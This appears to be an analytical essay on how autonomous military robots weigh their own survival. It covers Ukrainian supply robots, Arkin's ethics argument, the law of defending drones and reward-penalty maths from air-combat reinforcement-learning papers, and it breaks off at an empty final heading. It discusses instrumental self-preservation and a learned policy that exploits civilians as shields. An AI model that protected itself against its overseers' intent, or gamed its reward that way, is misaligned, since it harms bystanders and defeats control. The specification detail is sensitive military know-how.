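# Survival as a goal for autonomous military robots, and what it implies for goal specification

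## What it means for a robot to value its own survival

A military robot preserves itself when something in its hardware or software protects it from destruction. This can be a steel plate, a rule that sends it home when its battery is low, or a number for how much losing the robot matters relative to completing its mission. The number causes most of the problems because someone has to choose it, usually long before the robot meets the danger in question. If the number is poorly chosen, the robot either gets itself destroyed needlessly or fails to do its job.

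An unmanned supply vehicle of the kind Ukraine now sends to its front line might carry ammunition and water to a handful of soldiers 15 kilometres past the last point a truck can safely reach. It can carry up to 450 pounds, according to the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. If drones start hitting the road ahead when the robot is halfway there, it can continue and risk losing both the vehicle and the load. It canitself take another route, over ground that nobody has checked for mines, and arrive late or not at all. Or it can turn back, which would probably save the vehicle but leave the soldiers without the supplies.

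Whether the robot presses on or turns back, its software places a value on the vehicle. Always pressing on gives the vehicle no value relative to the load, while always turning back values it above anything it could carry. If a designer has the robot turn back once the chance of loss passes some threshold, that threshold sets how much delivery is worth one vehicle, even if nobody calculated it. Leaving survival out of the software sets the vehicle's value at zero, apart from whatever further use the mission has for it.

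At present, people mostly decide how much a robot's survival is worth. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, describes a soldier who spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. His side lost six ground robots trying to reach him before a seventh brought him out. An essay from the Hoover Institution puts a typical Ukrainian ground robot at roughly $24,000, so if those six were typical, the army lost about $144,000 and was ready to spend more. Bidochko thinks the loss was justifiable because the alternative was to keep sending rescue teams through the same ground. People made that decision, and Bidochko reports that most of the so-called autonomous systems in this war follow preset paths or steer around simple obstacles while operators make the important decisions.

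That changes when a robot loses contact with its operator, a state called lost link, which happens often on a front full of jammers. Bidochko lists the ability to continue or return after losing communications among the current priorities for autonomy. Choosing whether to continue or return is the same problem as the supply vehicle's, but no operator can be reached to decide, so someone has to specify the answer beforehand.

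### What the designer writes and what the robot does

A goal specification is the set of objectives, rewards, constraints and priorities that define what counts as doing well for a system. A survival value is any part of the specification that makes the robot's continued operation count in its choices. The survival weight is the number that sets how much losing the robot counts relative to the value of its mission.

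When a robot learns by trial and error, its designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores each state or action during training. The supply robot might gain points for each load it delivers, lose a few for each hour of delay, and lose many for a wrecked vehicle. The training program runs many simulated trips and adjusts the robot's software towards higher scores. This produces a policy, the rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. At the front, the robot uses the policy and not the reward function, so a designer who has read only the reward function does not yet know what the robot will do under fire.

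A constraint, unlike a reward, is a limit the system may not cross whatever it would gain, such as the edge of a permitted corridor. Designers can specify survival in either form, and the two may produce the same behavior on routine missions. Suppose one robot loses points if it is destroyed, and another may not take any route above a certain risk. Both avoid a dangerous road when they are carrying drinking water. When they are carrying the last ammunition for a position about to fall, the first robot will take the road if the delivery earns enough points to outweigh the penalty, while the second will stay where it is.

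How much of this applies to a given machine depends on how much it does alone. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Office of Naval Research, defines autonomy as a machine's capacity, once activated, to operate in the real world without external control for extended periods, in at least some areas of operation. The study counts a remotely piloted aircraft that does its own navigation as a robot, but not a remote-controlled toy car. Many of Ukraine's supply vehicles have little more autonomy than the toy car, so much of what follows about their survival values applies more to the next model than to the present one.

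### Four things called self-preservation

Engineers and soldiers use "survival" for at least four different arrangements. Arguments about whether robots should value their own survival often go wrong because the two sides have different arrangements in mind.

Protective hardware is the simplest way to help a robot survive. Ukrainian makers have begun fitting armour against fragments, according to iPress.ua's *Україна масово відправляє бойових роботів у "кілзону"* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Business Insider. Armour plays no part in the robot's decisions, but it reflects how much someone thought the vehicle was worth, because every plate adds weight, heat and cost. Bidochko finds that Ukraine has largely accepted heavier losses in return for mobility and quick replacement.

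Fixed protective behaviours work like reflexes. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (Baker, Wojcik and Phillips, 2025) gives a minimal example, a circuit breaker. A sensor measures the current in a circuit and a filter smooths out the noise. When the reading passes a threshold, the software opens the switch without weighing the value of the circuit against the job it was doing.

A survival term in the objective adds the loss of the robot, with a weight, to the same sum as the delivery, the delay and the fuel. The robot takes the action with the best total, which may mean protecting itself in some situations and accepting its own loss in others.

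Finally, a robot may protect itself even if nobody specified survival as a goal. A robot whose planning program has the single goal of delivering forty loads this month will avoid being wrecked before it finishes, but only as a means to making the deliveries. Instrumental convergence is the general claim that many different final goals give a capable agent the same intermediate goals, including survival.

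A robot may protect itself because its goal includes a survival term, meaning that survival counts for its own sake, or only because it must survive to finish its task. Its behavior after the task is done can show which. Suppose its only task was one delivery, which it has made. It now has a reason to prefer a safe road home to a minefield only if its goal includes a survival term. But if it also has deliveries to make next week, it will take the safe road either way, and an observer can't tell from the drive whether its goal includes a survival term.

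The survival term is clearly a value, since the robot weighs it against other things. A risk limit inside the route planner is also a value, though a more rigid one, because it affects the robot's choice but is never traded off against other goals. Armour is not a value, and neither is a reflex that operates below the level at which the robot makes choices. Survival as a means is harder to classify. It appears nowhere in the goal specification, so someone who audits the document will not find it, yet during the mission it can steer the robot just as a written value would. It seems best to call it a consequence of the robot's other values, which remains even if the survival term is deleted.

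The spacecraft paper shows how basic some engineers consider survival to be. Two of its authors work for the defence company AV, and the third advises the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which sponsored the work. They propose four functions for every autonomous system, large or small: survival, which they list first, success at the mission, working with other parts of the system, and making sense of situations. They include survival because "Autonomy cannot achieve its goals if it ceases to operate." This reason treats survival as a means, but the circuit breaker that carries it out is a reflex. The paper moves from one to the other without noting the difference, which is harmless for a circuit breaker.

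Although survival is first on the list, it does not always take priority. In the design Baker and colleagues describe, a higher element can override a lower one's protective loop, just as a person may keep hold of a hot object to stop it falling on somebody. The higher element can also sacrifice the lower one, as in their imagined example of a satellite that lets a section of its solar cells burn out to finish a critical mission. The design is a proposal, and its examples are deliberately simplified. It is good evidence of how some defence engineers think, but not of how a robot built this way would behave under attack.

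None of the four arrangements implies feeling or consciousness. The spacecraft paper says that autonomous systems "want" to ensure their own continuation, but the simplest case of its design is a circuit breaker, so "want" can only be a figure of speech. The design is modeled on the autonomic nervous system, which keeps blood pressure and temperature within the limits of survival, ordinarily without conscious involvement. Lin and colleagues likewise set aside whether machines can think, because their definition of autonomy doesn't depend on the answer. In a follow-up paper, *Robots in War*, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) count the absence of emotion and stress among the military attractions of robots. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has gone further and treated a robot's freedom from any need to protect itself as an ethical advantage. A survival weight is a number in a sum and does not reintroduce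 fear, but it can still make a robot act in ways that look like fear, and that behavior may be what matters to someone in an armed robot's line of fire.

### Asimov's Third Law

The idea that a robot should value its own survival is familiar from Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround", published in March 1942, which set out three laws for robots. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the others. An armed robot could not keep the First Law, but many people still think a sensible robot would put its survival last, below obedience.

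In the story, that ranking goes wrong. Two men on Mercury send a robot named Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool, but something near the pool is dangerous to him. His makers have strengthened his Third Law because he cost so much to build, and the Second Law has only a weak effect because the order was given casually. He circles the pool at the distance where the two laws balance. The men put a chemical that could destroy him in his path, hoping to drive him home, but he settles into a different circle. He breaks out only when one of the men walks into mortal danger, which brings in the First Law.

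Speedy failed because the laws were written as a strict ranking but implemented as weights. Under a strict ranking, even a mumbled order takes priority over any amount of danger to the robot, but someone had increased one of Speedy's weights to protect an investment. Lin and colleagues cite Asimov's laws as a case of simple rules that produce unexpected dilemmas. A short story proves nothing about real machines, but a real contractor could make the same mistake of specifying a ranking in the requirements document and implementing weights in the code.

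### What a lost robot costs

Speedy's makers strengthened his drive to protect himself because he was expensive, and real armed forces also classify their machines by how much losing one would matter. Drone Wars UK's *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2024), a critical account of the Royal Air Force's plans for uncrewed aircraft, describes three tiers. The lowest tier holds expendable aircraft, which last for one mission or very few. The middle tier holds attritable aircraft, which should survive but which the force can accept losing. The top tier holds costly aircraft of high strategic value, and losing one would significantly affect how the air force fights.

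An expendable robot is destroyed in doing its job, so its survival is useful only until it reaches the target. The Ukrainian firm Ratel Robotics started with such a robot in late 2023. It was in effect a self-propelled platform that carried anti-tank mines to a target. The company's machines now cost between $2,000 and $40,000 depending on size and function, its director told iPress.ua.

An attritable robot is built to be reused but is cheap enough that a commander can accept losing it. UK Defence Journal's *RAF looking at new autonomous collaborative platform drones* quotes the RAF strategy, which describes combat loss as "whilst undesirable, acceptable". Ukraine's supply robots fit this category. The Hoover Institution gives a price of $24,000, and Small Wars Journal gives $10,000 to $30,000 for a robot that held a defensive position. The Hoover essay calls the supply robots expendable,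 and soldiers talk about them as consumables, but units keep sending them out until they fail to come back.

The RAF's test for the costly class is how a loss would affect the fighting, with no price threshold. *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2026), from JAPCC, a NATO air-power centre, calls scarce, high-value platforms "exquisite", though it is referring to crewed ones. On the ground, Ukraine's association of robot makers estimates that one conventional armoured infantry vehicle costs as much as 77 ground robots, or about $1.8 million at $24,000 per robot. That vehicle is also crewed, but an uncrewed machine at the same price would give its designer a much stronger reason to give survival a large weight than any supply robot does.

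Even within one class of robot, the purchase price is a poor guide to how much weight survival should get. When an army loses a reusable robot, it mostly loses the trips the robot would still have made, and their number depends on where it works. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*, reports that machines which once ran 12 to 15 missions now last three or four near Kupiansk. A commander in UNIAN's *Українські військові вимушено перетворюють штурмових роботів на "курʼєрів"* gives the same three or four for the Kharkiv region, where Kupiansk lies, and 15 to 20 for quieter sectors. Both reports rely on officers of the Khartiia corps, so they are hardly independent, but the gap between sectors is wide. A robot that returns from a run near Kupiansk has perhaps two or three runs left, so bringing it back is worth less there than in a quieter sector.

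Scarcity, however, makes a robot's survival more valuable. The same commander told Business Insider that his biggest problem was finding enough robots, and that his unit had put machine-gun robots on supply runs and given up some fire-support missions as a result. For him, losing a $24,000 vehicle may mean losing an operation that no amount of money could restore that week. A designer who fixes one survival weight at the factory has to guess at both conditions, which can change from month to month.

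## Deciding whether the robot should protect itself

A designer who can't predict what a robot will be worth next month could set its survival weight at zero. For an armed robot there is also a moral case for zero, and Ronald Arkin made the best-known version in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He gives six reasons to expect that armed robots could one day treat civilians better than human soldiers do. The first is that a robot has no need to stay alive.

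### Arkin's argument

Arkin argues that self-preservation need not be "a foremost drive, if at all" for a military robot. Suppose a car approaches a checkpoint without slowing down. The driver may be a suicide bomber or may have missed the sign. A soldier who waits to find out may die, a soldier who fires may kill a civilian, and fear pushes the soldier towards firing. A robot has no such fear unless someone builds it in, so it can let the car come closer and use the extra seconds to identify the driver, at the risk of being destroyed if the driver is a bomber. Its commander can also sacrifice it "without reservation".

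Arkin makes the argument in words, but a sum makes it easier to see what it depends on. Let p be the probability that the driver is hostile, and q the probability that a hostile driver destroys the robot if it waits. Let L be the survival weight and C the cost of killing a civilian. Waiting has an expected cost of p × q × L, and firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. A robot that picks the cheaper action fires when

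p × q × L > (1 − p) × C

In an invented example, C is 100 and q is one half. If L is also 100, the robot fires once it is more than 67% sure that the driver is hostile. If L is 10, it must be about 95% sure, and if L is zero, it never fires to save itself.

But L is rarely the only term on its side of the sum. If five soldiers are standing behind the robot, the bomber would kill them too, so their lives are added to L. If each life is weighted at 100, even a robot that gives its own survival no weight opens fire at 29%. Arkin's argument is therefore weaker when the robot has people to protect than when it is alone.

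It also assumes that soldiers kill civilians because they are afraid for themselves. Some surely do, but most of the misconduct Arkin documents has other causes. He cites a US Army Surgeon General's survey from Iraq that linked mistreatment of civilians to anger, heavy combat and the loss of a team member. His list of explanations for war crimes includes revenge, poor training, unclear orders and pleasure in killing. He also cites Second World War interviews in which only 15% of soldiers had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have since disputed that figure, but it is hardly evidence that soldiers shoot too soon. Arkin expects robots to be free of anger too, which on his evidence may matter more than their indifference to being destroyed.

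Waiting also helps only if it gives the robot better information. If its sensors can't tell a rifle from a shovel even at ten metres, waiting only delays the robot's destruction by a few seconds. Arkin counts on better sensors, and he lists telling combatants from civilians among the problems still to solve. In a chapter for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), he thought ethical software for robots was likely a decade or two away from battlefield use.

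Finally, the commander must not care much about losing the machine. "Without reservation" describes the commander's attitude, which the robot's designer can't control. The Ukrainian commander who gave up fire-support missions because he had too few robots would be reluctant to lose one. He might tell his operators to keep the machines back, or ask the maker for a version that protects itself, and then L is no longer zero. Survival as a means can have the same effect without anyone asking for it, because a planner that counts the robot's remaining tasks will use them in place of L.

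*Lethality and Autonomous Robots*, an earlier paper from Arkin's own laboratory, shows how naturally survival becomes one of a robot's goals. In it, Arkin and Moshkina described an armed robot that decides for itself when to use lethal force, either to support its mission or for its "own self-preservation". They called the ethics of such a robot unclear and set out to survey soldiers, researchers, policymakers and the public about it.

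Arkin's argument gives a good reason for an armed robot not to shoot someone merely to save itself. It doesn't follow that the robot should ignore the risk of its own loss when it chooses a road, a speed or a time to turn back. Arkin offers no experiment on either point, and he admits it is too early to know whether his project will succeed.

### Restraint has to come from somewhere

In November 2012, *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch objected that such weapons would lack the human qualities that help limit the killing of civilians. It also feared that nobody could be held accountable for the harm they did, which would make the law a weaker deterrent.

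The checkpoint sum shows why the first objection matters for Arkin. Setting L at zero removes a reason to fire, but only C gives the robot a reason to hold fire. If C is also zero, the sum is zero for both actions and the robot may do either. Arkin's answer is separate software, the ethical governor, which blocks attacks that would break the laws of war.

In a later report, which Common Dreams quotes, Human Rights Watch went further and argued that autonomous weapons "cannot be programmed to give value to human life". Taken literally, this is wrong, because a programmer can set a value for C. But no choice of survival weight can meet the organisation's deeper complaint, which is that a number isn't compassion and that these weapons would offend human dignity even if they never made a mistake.

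The worry about accountability applies to the survival weight. Suppose a robot fires to save itself and kills a family. The engineer who set L may have done so years earlier with an empty road in mind, and the officer who sent the robot out may never have heard of the number. A written weight at least gives investigators some evidence, if someone also recorded who chose it and why.

### Careful about firing, careless about everything else

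A robot without survival as a goal may hold its fire longer but still be more dangerous to the people around it. Much of what keeps a vehicle safe also keeps bystanders safe. A robot that avoids collisions to protect itself will usually avoid hitting pedestrians too, and an aircraft that keeps away from missiles is less likely to crash into a house. If the designer removes the survival goal, bystanders lose this protection unless the specification also includes their safety as a goal. Without either goal, a supply robot full of ammunition might have no reason to avoid exploding in a village street, where it could harm residents.

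A robot indifferent to its own survival may also draw fire into places where there was none. Arkin wants the robot to be able to stay put under threat, which is admirable at an isolated checkpoint, but in an occupied apartment block it keeps the enemy shooting at the building.

A strong survival value has its own dangers, though. The robot might flee at high speed through a crowd. If it learned by trial and error against opponents who avoid hitting civilians, it might discover that it lasts longer near civilians. A reward for lasting longer would then favour using human shields, which nobody had asked for, unless something else in the specification ruled it out.

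Whether valuing its own survival makes a robot safer depends mainly on what the robot can do to survive. An unarmed carrier can only slow down, hide, turn round or take another road, and most of these are harmless to bystanders. An armed robot can also shoot, which could hit bystanders. This conclusion rests on reasoning rather than experiments, since the nearest experiments are simulated dogfights with no civilians present.

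### What a robot is worth beside a civilian

Arkin asks how a robot can do better than a soldier. In 2008 the law professor Kenneth Anderson asked whether the soldier was the right model, in a post on the law blog Opinio Juris titled *The Ethically Ideal Autonomous Battlefield Robot as Ethically Ideal Human Soldier?* An ideal soldier follows two rules. Distinction forbids aiming at anything but a military target, whatever the advantage. Proportionality requires the soldier to weigh the harm an attack will do to civilians against the military advantage it will bring. A robot could in principle follow both, but it is a machine without a human being's moral worth, so Anderson wondered whether it should put any value on itself at civilians' expense.

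His answer allows for some. Military equipment is part of military advantage, and armies have often been willing to lose many soldiers to protect equipment they needed. A robot can therefore count in the weighing, but only for what it adds to the fight. It adds nothing if its side is winning so easily that one more robot makes no difference. Anderson gave Kosovo as an example of a conflict where one side arguably had such an advantage.

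The same reasoning is uncomfortable when applied to a human soldier. Anderson asked whether a soldier's life, apart from its military use, may ever be weighed against a civilian's. He recalled the philosopher Michael Walzer telling him that it may not, because allowing this would destroy the distinction between combatants and civilians. Anderson also noticed that commanders in practice include their soldiers' human worth in what they call military advantage. A commenter on his post thought that whole societies do this, putting their own soldiers ahead of enemy civilians whatever the theory requires.

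No one is required to count a robot's survival when weighing an attack against civilian harm. If it is given any weight, someone must be able to justify that weight as military advantage in that place and at that time. The limit on the weight therefore changes with circumstances. A weight that was defensible in a desperate week may be indefensible a month later, when the front has moved and replacements have arrived.

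### Reasons to bring it back

Militaries have several ordinary reasons to preserve a robot that Arkin would readily sacrifice. Cost and scarcity are obvious ones, but the value of the current mission is often a bigger one. Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International Law and the Military Use of Unmanned Maritime Systems*, describe the Sea Hunter, a 40-metre uncrewed ship that follows enemy submarines. Under human supervision, it can operate for three months at a time and patrol up to 10,000 nautical miles. If it sinks in the second week, the navy loses the ship and more than two months of tracking, and probably loses track of the submarine. Schmitt and Goddard call the ship's price "a mere $23 million", which is cheap for a warship but roughly 950 times the price of a typical Ukrainian ground robot.

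Capture differs from destruction because the other side gets the machine. In December 2016 Chinese forces seized an American underwater drone about 50 nautical miles off the Philippine coast and returned it about five days later. The US government said the drone was on routine operations and claimed it as a "sovereign immune vessel". It had been collecting data such as salinity, water temperature and the speed of sound, which are useful for hunting submarines.

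A survival value that counts only physical damage would have rated this episode a success, because the drone returned intact. If capture matters more than destruction, the designer has to define survival as continued operation under its own side's control. The best protection may then be to erase the data or even destroy the machine, which is the opposite of what most people mean by self-preservation. A supply robot with commercial parts and no secrets doesn't need these protections against capture.

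Each of these reasons supports some care for the robot, but not all of them support a separate survival term. A planner that already assigns value to three months of tracking will already favor keeping the ship afloat. If the designer adds a survival weight based on those same three months, the designer counts them twice and makes the robot more cautious than intended. A separate term makes sense for whatever the mission objective leaves out, such as next year's patrols, the replacement cost or the secrets on board.

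### Using force to defend an empty machine

It is less settled whether anyone may lawfully shoot to protect an uncrewed craft than whether the craft is worth protecting. During a war, forces may attack enemy fighters and weapons without waiting to be threatened, limited mainly by the rules of distinction and proportionality. Self-defence matters most in peacetime or near a war that the robot's own side is not fighting, and many surveillance robots work in these settings.

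American forces have standing rules of engagement that cover self-defence. The current version, which took effect in June 2005 according to the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), covers all military operations outside US territory. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's text, unit commanders always keep the "inherent right and obligation" to defend their unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. *Unit Self-Defence* (Henderson and Cavanagh, 2014) likewise describes a right that belongs to unit commanders and extends to other units of their nation. So a robot has no right of self-defence of its own, and if it fires to protect itself, it does so on a commander's authority.

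The rule's purpose also fits robots badly. Trumbull, in *The Basis of Unit Self-Defense and Implications for the Use of Force*, introduces the rule as part of a commander's responsibility to protect troops, and it is unclear whether an empty aircraft is a unit, part of one, or just property. Herb Lin, in *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense* (2016), writes that when a missile-targeting anti-aircraft radar locks onto a crewed American aircraft, the crew may have the right to destroy the radar. He asks whether a drone's operator could do the same if the radar had locked onto the drone, and says he has no opinion on the right answer. The question was still open in 2021, when the *Naval Law Review* published an article by Lucianna Stamper on whether states can use force to defend unmanned systems.

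States mainly disagree about how serious an attack must be to justify force in self-defence. William Biggerstaff, a US military lawyer, explains the dispute in the Lieber Institute's *The U.S. Turkish Drone Shootdown Over Syria and the Jus Ad Bellum* (2023). Outside narrow exceptions, destroying another state's military aircraft is a use of force, whether or not anyone is on board. But a state may respond with force in self-defence only if it has suffered an "armed attack" or faces an imminent one. The International Court of Justice reserves that term for the gravest uses of force, though it has allowed that the mining of a single military vessel might qualify. The United States recognises no such threshold, and Biggerstaff summarises its position as treating all attacks as armed attacks. However, the American statements he quotes refer to "deadly force", and one could reasonably ask whether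 that includes a missile aimed at an aircraft with nobody on board.

Biggerstaff examines a case from October 2023, when an armed Turkish drone flew towards American troops in Syria, inside a zone the United States had declared restricted. The Americans made about a dozen calls to Turkish officials, and an F-16 shot the drone down when it came within 550 yards. Biggerstaff thinks the shootdown was lawful, partly because the drone kept approaching after the warnings. The two allies exchanged complaints, and there were no further hostilities.

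People on the ground judge a drone's intent by its movement, so a drone that ignores warnings looks like an attacker. If its goals give no weight to its own survival, danger to itself will not make it turn away. A moderate survival value, or a simple rule to heed warnings, could prevent both the loss of the drone and a dispute between governments.

### What Iran's missile revealed about price

In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy surveillance drone, a variant of the large RQ-4 Global Hawk, with a surface-to-air missile. Iran said the drone was in Iranian airspace, while the United States said it was in international airspace, according to The Week's *Trump says he called off Iran strikes*. President Trump then prepared to strike three Iranian targets. By his account, a general told him that 150 people would die, and he called off the strikes ten minutes beforehand because this was "not proportionate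 to shooting down an unmanned drone".

The details are uncertain. The New York Times reported that planes were already in the air, but Trump told NBC that they weren't and that he had not given final approval, according to DW's *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll* (2019). Trump had other reasons to hold back. Fortune (2019) noted that he had long opposed being drawn into a Middle Eastern war. His reference to proportionality was a political judgement about retaliation and doesn't settle the legal question.

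Even so, the episode gives a rough idea of how much one government valued a drone. The United States prepared three strikes in response to losing one, but in the end was not willing to kill 150 Iranians over it. Iran apparently made a similar judgment. The War Zone's *Here’s Everything We Know About The U.S. Strikes On Iran* (2019) reported that Iranian officials said they had refrained from shooting down a crewed American aircraft at around the same time. If that is true, Iran chose the uncrewed aircraft because the consequences would be milder.

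This case weakens the idea that an uncrewed aircraft needs less protection because nobody dies in it. The threat of retaliation gives a crewed aircraft some protection. It gives an uncrewed one less, so opponents may shoot at it more readily, and it may have to rely on evasion, decoys or distance instead. A designer who lets it shoot back would risk people's lives to protect an aircraft, when a president had judged that the loss of one didn't justify killing 150 people. One case can't establish how much risk to people is justified in general, but it suggests that a survival value should influence where the aircraft flies long before it influences the use of a weapon.

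### What "acceptable loss" leaves open

The RAF describes the loss of an attritable aircraft as "undesirable but acceptable." This implies that the aircraft's survival has some weight, but less than the value of some missions. The phrase doesn't specify that weight or which missions justify a loss. It is also written for commanders, who can judge the situation and refuse a loss they are allowed to accept. A robot out of contact can make that judgment only if someone has turned the phrase into software.

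The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters, raise the same difficulty as Ukraine's ground robots but cost much more. One might have to stay between an enemy missile and a pilot. Its goals have to give its own survival less weight than the pilot's life but more weight than a routine patrol. The label "attritable" doesn't distinguish between these situations.

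Even an expendable attack drone may need more than one survival weight if it can detect and dodge interceptors. Its survival matters only on the way to the target, so a fixed weight would be wrong for at least part of the flight. Dodging an interceptor is worthless if it uses so much battery that the drone can't reach the target.

### Questions to answer before choosing a survival weight

- What can the robot do to save itself? If it can shoot, the designer should decide separately whether survival may ever count as a reason to fire. Units short of robots move the same machines between armed and unarmed work, so a weight chosen for one role may turn up in the other.
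- What does the mission already protect? The designer should run the planner with the survival term switched off and see how careful the robot is. Only the care that is still missing needs a weight.
- Who else gets hurt if the robot is destroyed, or if it escapes? Those people need their own place in the specification, since the robot's interest in itself will protect them only by accident.
- Is capture better or worse than destruction?
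- Who may change the number when the robot's worth changes?
- Is there a war on? In peacetime, losing a cheap robot in the wrong airspace can start a crisis that costs far more than the robot.
- Which person has agreed to lose it, and for what? If the only answer is the word "attritable" in a procurement document, nobody has decided yet.

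## Writing survival into the objective

Once people agree that the robot's survival should matter, a designer still has to express this in a form a computer can use. The designer can impose a one-time penalty for losing the robot, give a reward for each period it keeps operating, limit the probability of loss, or compute a risk score that triggers protective behaviour when it exceeds a threshold. These four methods can lead to the same choice on one road and different choices on another, and each fails in a different way.

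### A penalty for losing the robot

In the earlier example, the supply vehicle is halfway to the soldiers, with drones over the road ahead. A delivery is worth 100 points. The direct route succeeds with probability 0.8 and loses the vehicle with probability 0.2. The long route succeeds with probability 0.6 and loses the vehicle with probability 0.05. In the remaining 35% of cases, the vehicle gets stuck or arrives too late, and returns without helping anyone. Turning back is safe and scores 0.

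If L is the survival weight, the expected scores are:

- direct route: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × L = 80 − 0.2L
- long route: 0.6 × 100 − 0.05 × L = 60 − 0.05L
- turning back: 0

When L is zero, the direct route scores 20 points more than the long one. Each point added to L takes 0.2 off the direct route's score but only 0.05 off the long route's, so the gap shrinks by 0.15. The two routes tie when L is 20 ÷ 0.15, or about 133. Beyond that, the long route scores higher, but its score falls to zero at L = 1,200, and above that the vehicle turns back.

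| Survival weight L | Direct route | Long route | Turning back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 60 | 0 | Direct |
| 100 | 60 | 55 | 0 | Direct |
| 200 | 40 | 50 | 0 | Long |
| 1,000 | −120 | 10 | 0 | Long |
| 1,500 | −220 | −15 | 0 | Turn back |

Two officers who disagree about whether L should be 300 or 900 don't need to settle it for this road, because the vehicle does the same thing either way. Choosing between 100 and 150 does change what it does. Working out the switching points first and then asking people which side of them they want to be on is probably easier than asking for a number.

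The choice depends only on the ratio of the penalty for losing the vehicle to the value of the delivery. The vehicle takes the direct route when that ratio is below about 1.33 and turns back when it is above 12. If the penalty is set at $24,000, the cost of a typical Ukrainian ground robot, the vehicle takes the direct route only with a load worth more than $18,000 and turns back with any load worth less than $2,000.

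The penalty's effect also depends on the robot's estimate of the danger. Suppose more drones arrive, and the direct route now has a 0.7 probability of success and a 0.3 probability of losing the vehicle. The first switching point drops from 133 to 40, so a vehicle with an L of 100 switches to the long route. That is sensible if the estimate is right, but if it's wrong, the vehicle behaves exactly like one with a different survival weight, and someone watching it drive can't tell a bad weight from a bad estimate.

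A valuable enough load outweighs any penalty, so a scoring mistake can also send the vehicle into danger. With L at 1,000, the vehicle takes the long route when carrying an ordinary load. If a clerk adds a zero to the value of the mail, the direct route scores 600 and the long one 550, so the vehicle takes the more dangerous direct route.

Learning by trial and error can weaken the survival penalty, because most training programs multiply each reward by a discount factor slightly below one for every step of delay. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) used a factor of 0.95 to train simulated fighter aircraft. If the supply vehicle learned with that factor and drones usually hit it on the way home, 50 steps after the delivery, an L of 1,000 would weigh only about 77 against the delivery. *Intent-Context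 Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (Fu and Yang, 2026) used 0.99 for a simulated reconnaissance drone, and with that factor the same loss would weigh about 605. The discount factor is therefore part of the survival weight, but it is usually listed among the technical settings, where an officer reviewing the penalty is unlikely to look.

### What air-combat researchers charge for an aircraft

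Papers on simulated air combat often report the penalty for losing an aircraft, so they are useful for seeing how researchers set it. Their scoring scales differ, which makes the raw penalties hard to compare directly. A simplified duel allows a rough comparison. Breaking off scores 0, and attacking ends with one of the two aircraft destroyed. If a kill adds K points and a loss subtracts L, attacking has a higher expected score than breaking off when the chance of winning is above L ÷ (L + K). This ignores the smaller rewards for position and distance that most of the papers add.

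In *Light Aircraft Game* (Cao, 2025), an aircraft loses 200 points if a missile shoots it down and gains 200 if it shoots down an enemy. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues deducted 2 points for a loss and awarded between 1 and 2 for a kill, depending partly on the angle of attack. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) moved to three dimensions and deducted 5 points for a loss or a crash. In this system, a commander policy chooses which of several other policies flies the aircraft. The attack policy earns up to 10 points for a kill from directly behind, while the commander policy earns at most 5.

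| Paper and policy | Cost of own loss | Reward for a kill | Chance of winning needed to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, fight policy | 2 | 1 to 2 | 50% to 67% |
| Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, attack policy | 5 | 1 to 10 | 33% to 83% |
| Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, commander policy | 5 | 1 to 5 | 50% to 83% |

The last two rows describe the same aircraft. Its commander policy needs at least even odds, but once it hands over control, the attack policy would accept odds of two to one against for a shot from behind. So a robot with several layers of software can have several survival weights, and someone who checks only the top layer will miss the others.

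Two Chinese papers apply some penalties to the whole team. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2026) gives a team 1,000 points for winning and subtracts 1,000 for losing, with no separate penalty for the loss of a single aircraft. An aircraft does receive a small penalty at every step while a missile is chasing it, and the penalty grows as the missile gets closer. After weighting, a win adds 300 points, a defeat subtracts 300, and the missile penalty is at most 0.3 per step, so it would take 1,000 steps at the maximum penalty to equal one defeat. *DRG-MAPPO* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, keeps the missile penalty but adds a separate penalty for each aircraft lost, which the whole team shares.

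A team reward suits attritable aircraft fairly well, since the team can sacrifice one of them to win the battle. But a team that wins and loses three of its four aircraft gets the same reward for winning as one that brings all four home, even though it has fewer aircraft left for later battles.

These researchers mostly justify their numbers in terms of training. Li and colleagues chose their weights empirically and kept them fixed in every experiment. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues deducted 5 points for leaving the area so that a pilot that killed two opponents and then left would end with a negative total. They also tried penalising the aircraft hit by friendly fire as well as the one that fired. Friendly fire became rarer, but more battles ended in draws, and they kept the original reward because it performed better. That is a reasonable way to train a simulated pilot, but a procurement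 officer can learn very little from it about what a real aircraft is worth, and a team that copies the reward into a real programme also copies the survival weight.

Newer tools make it easier to see what such a term does. The simulator in *BVR Sim* (2026) adds up separately weighted rewards, including one for survival, and can show how much each contributed to the total. A user can switch off any reward by setting its weight to zero. Training the same aircraft with and without the survival term would show how much caution the term adds, at least in the simulator.

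### A bonus for staying in operation

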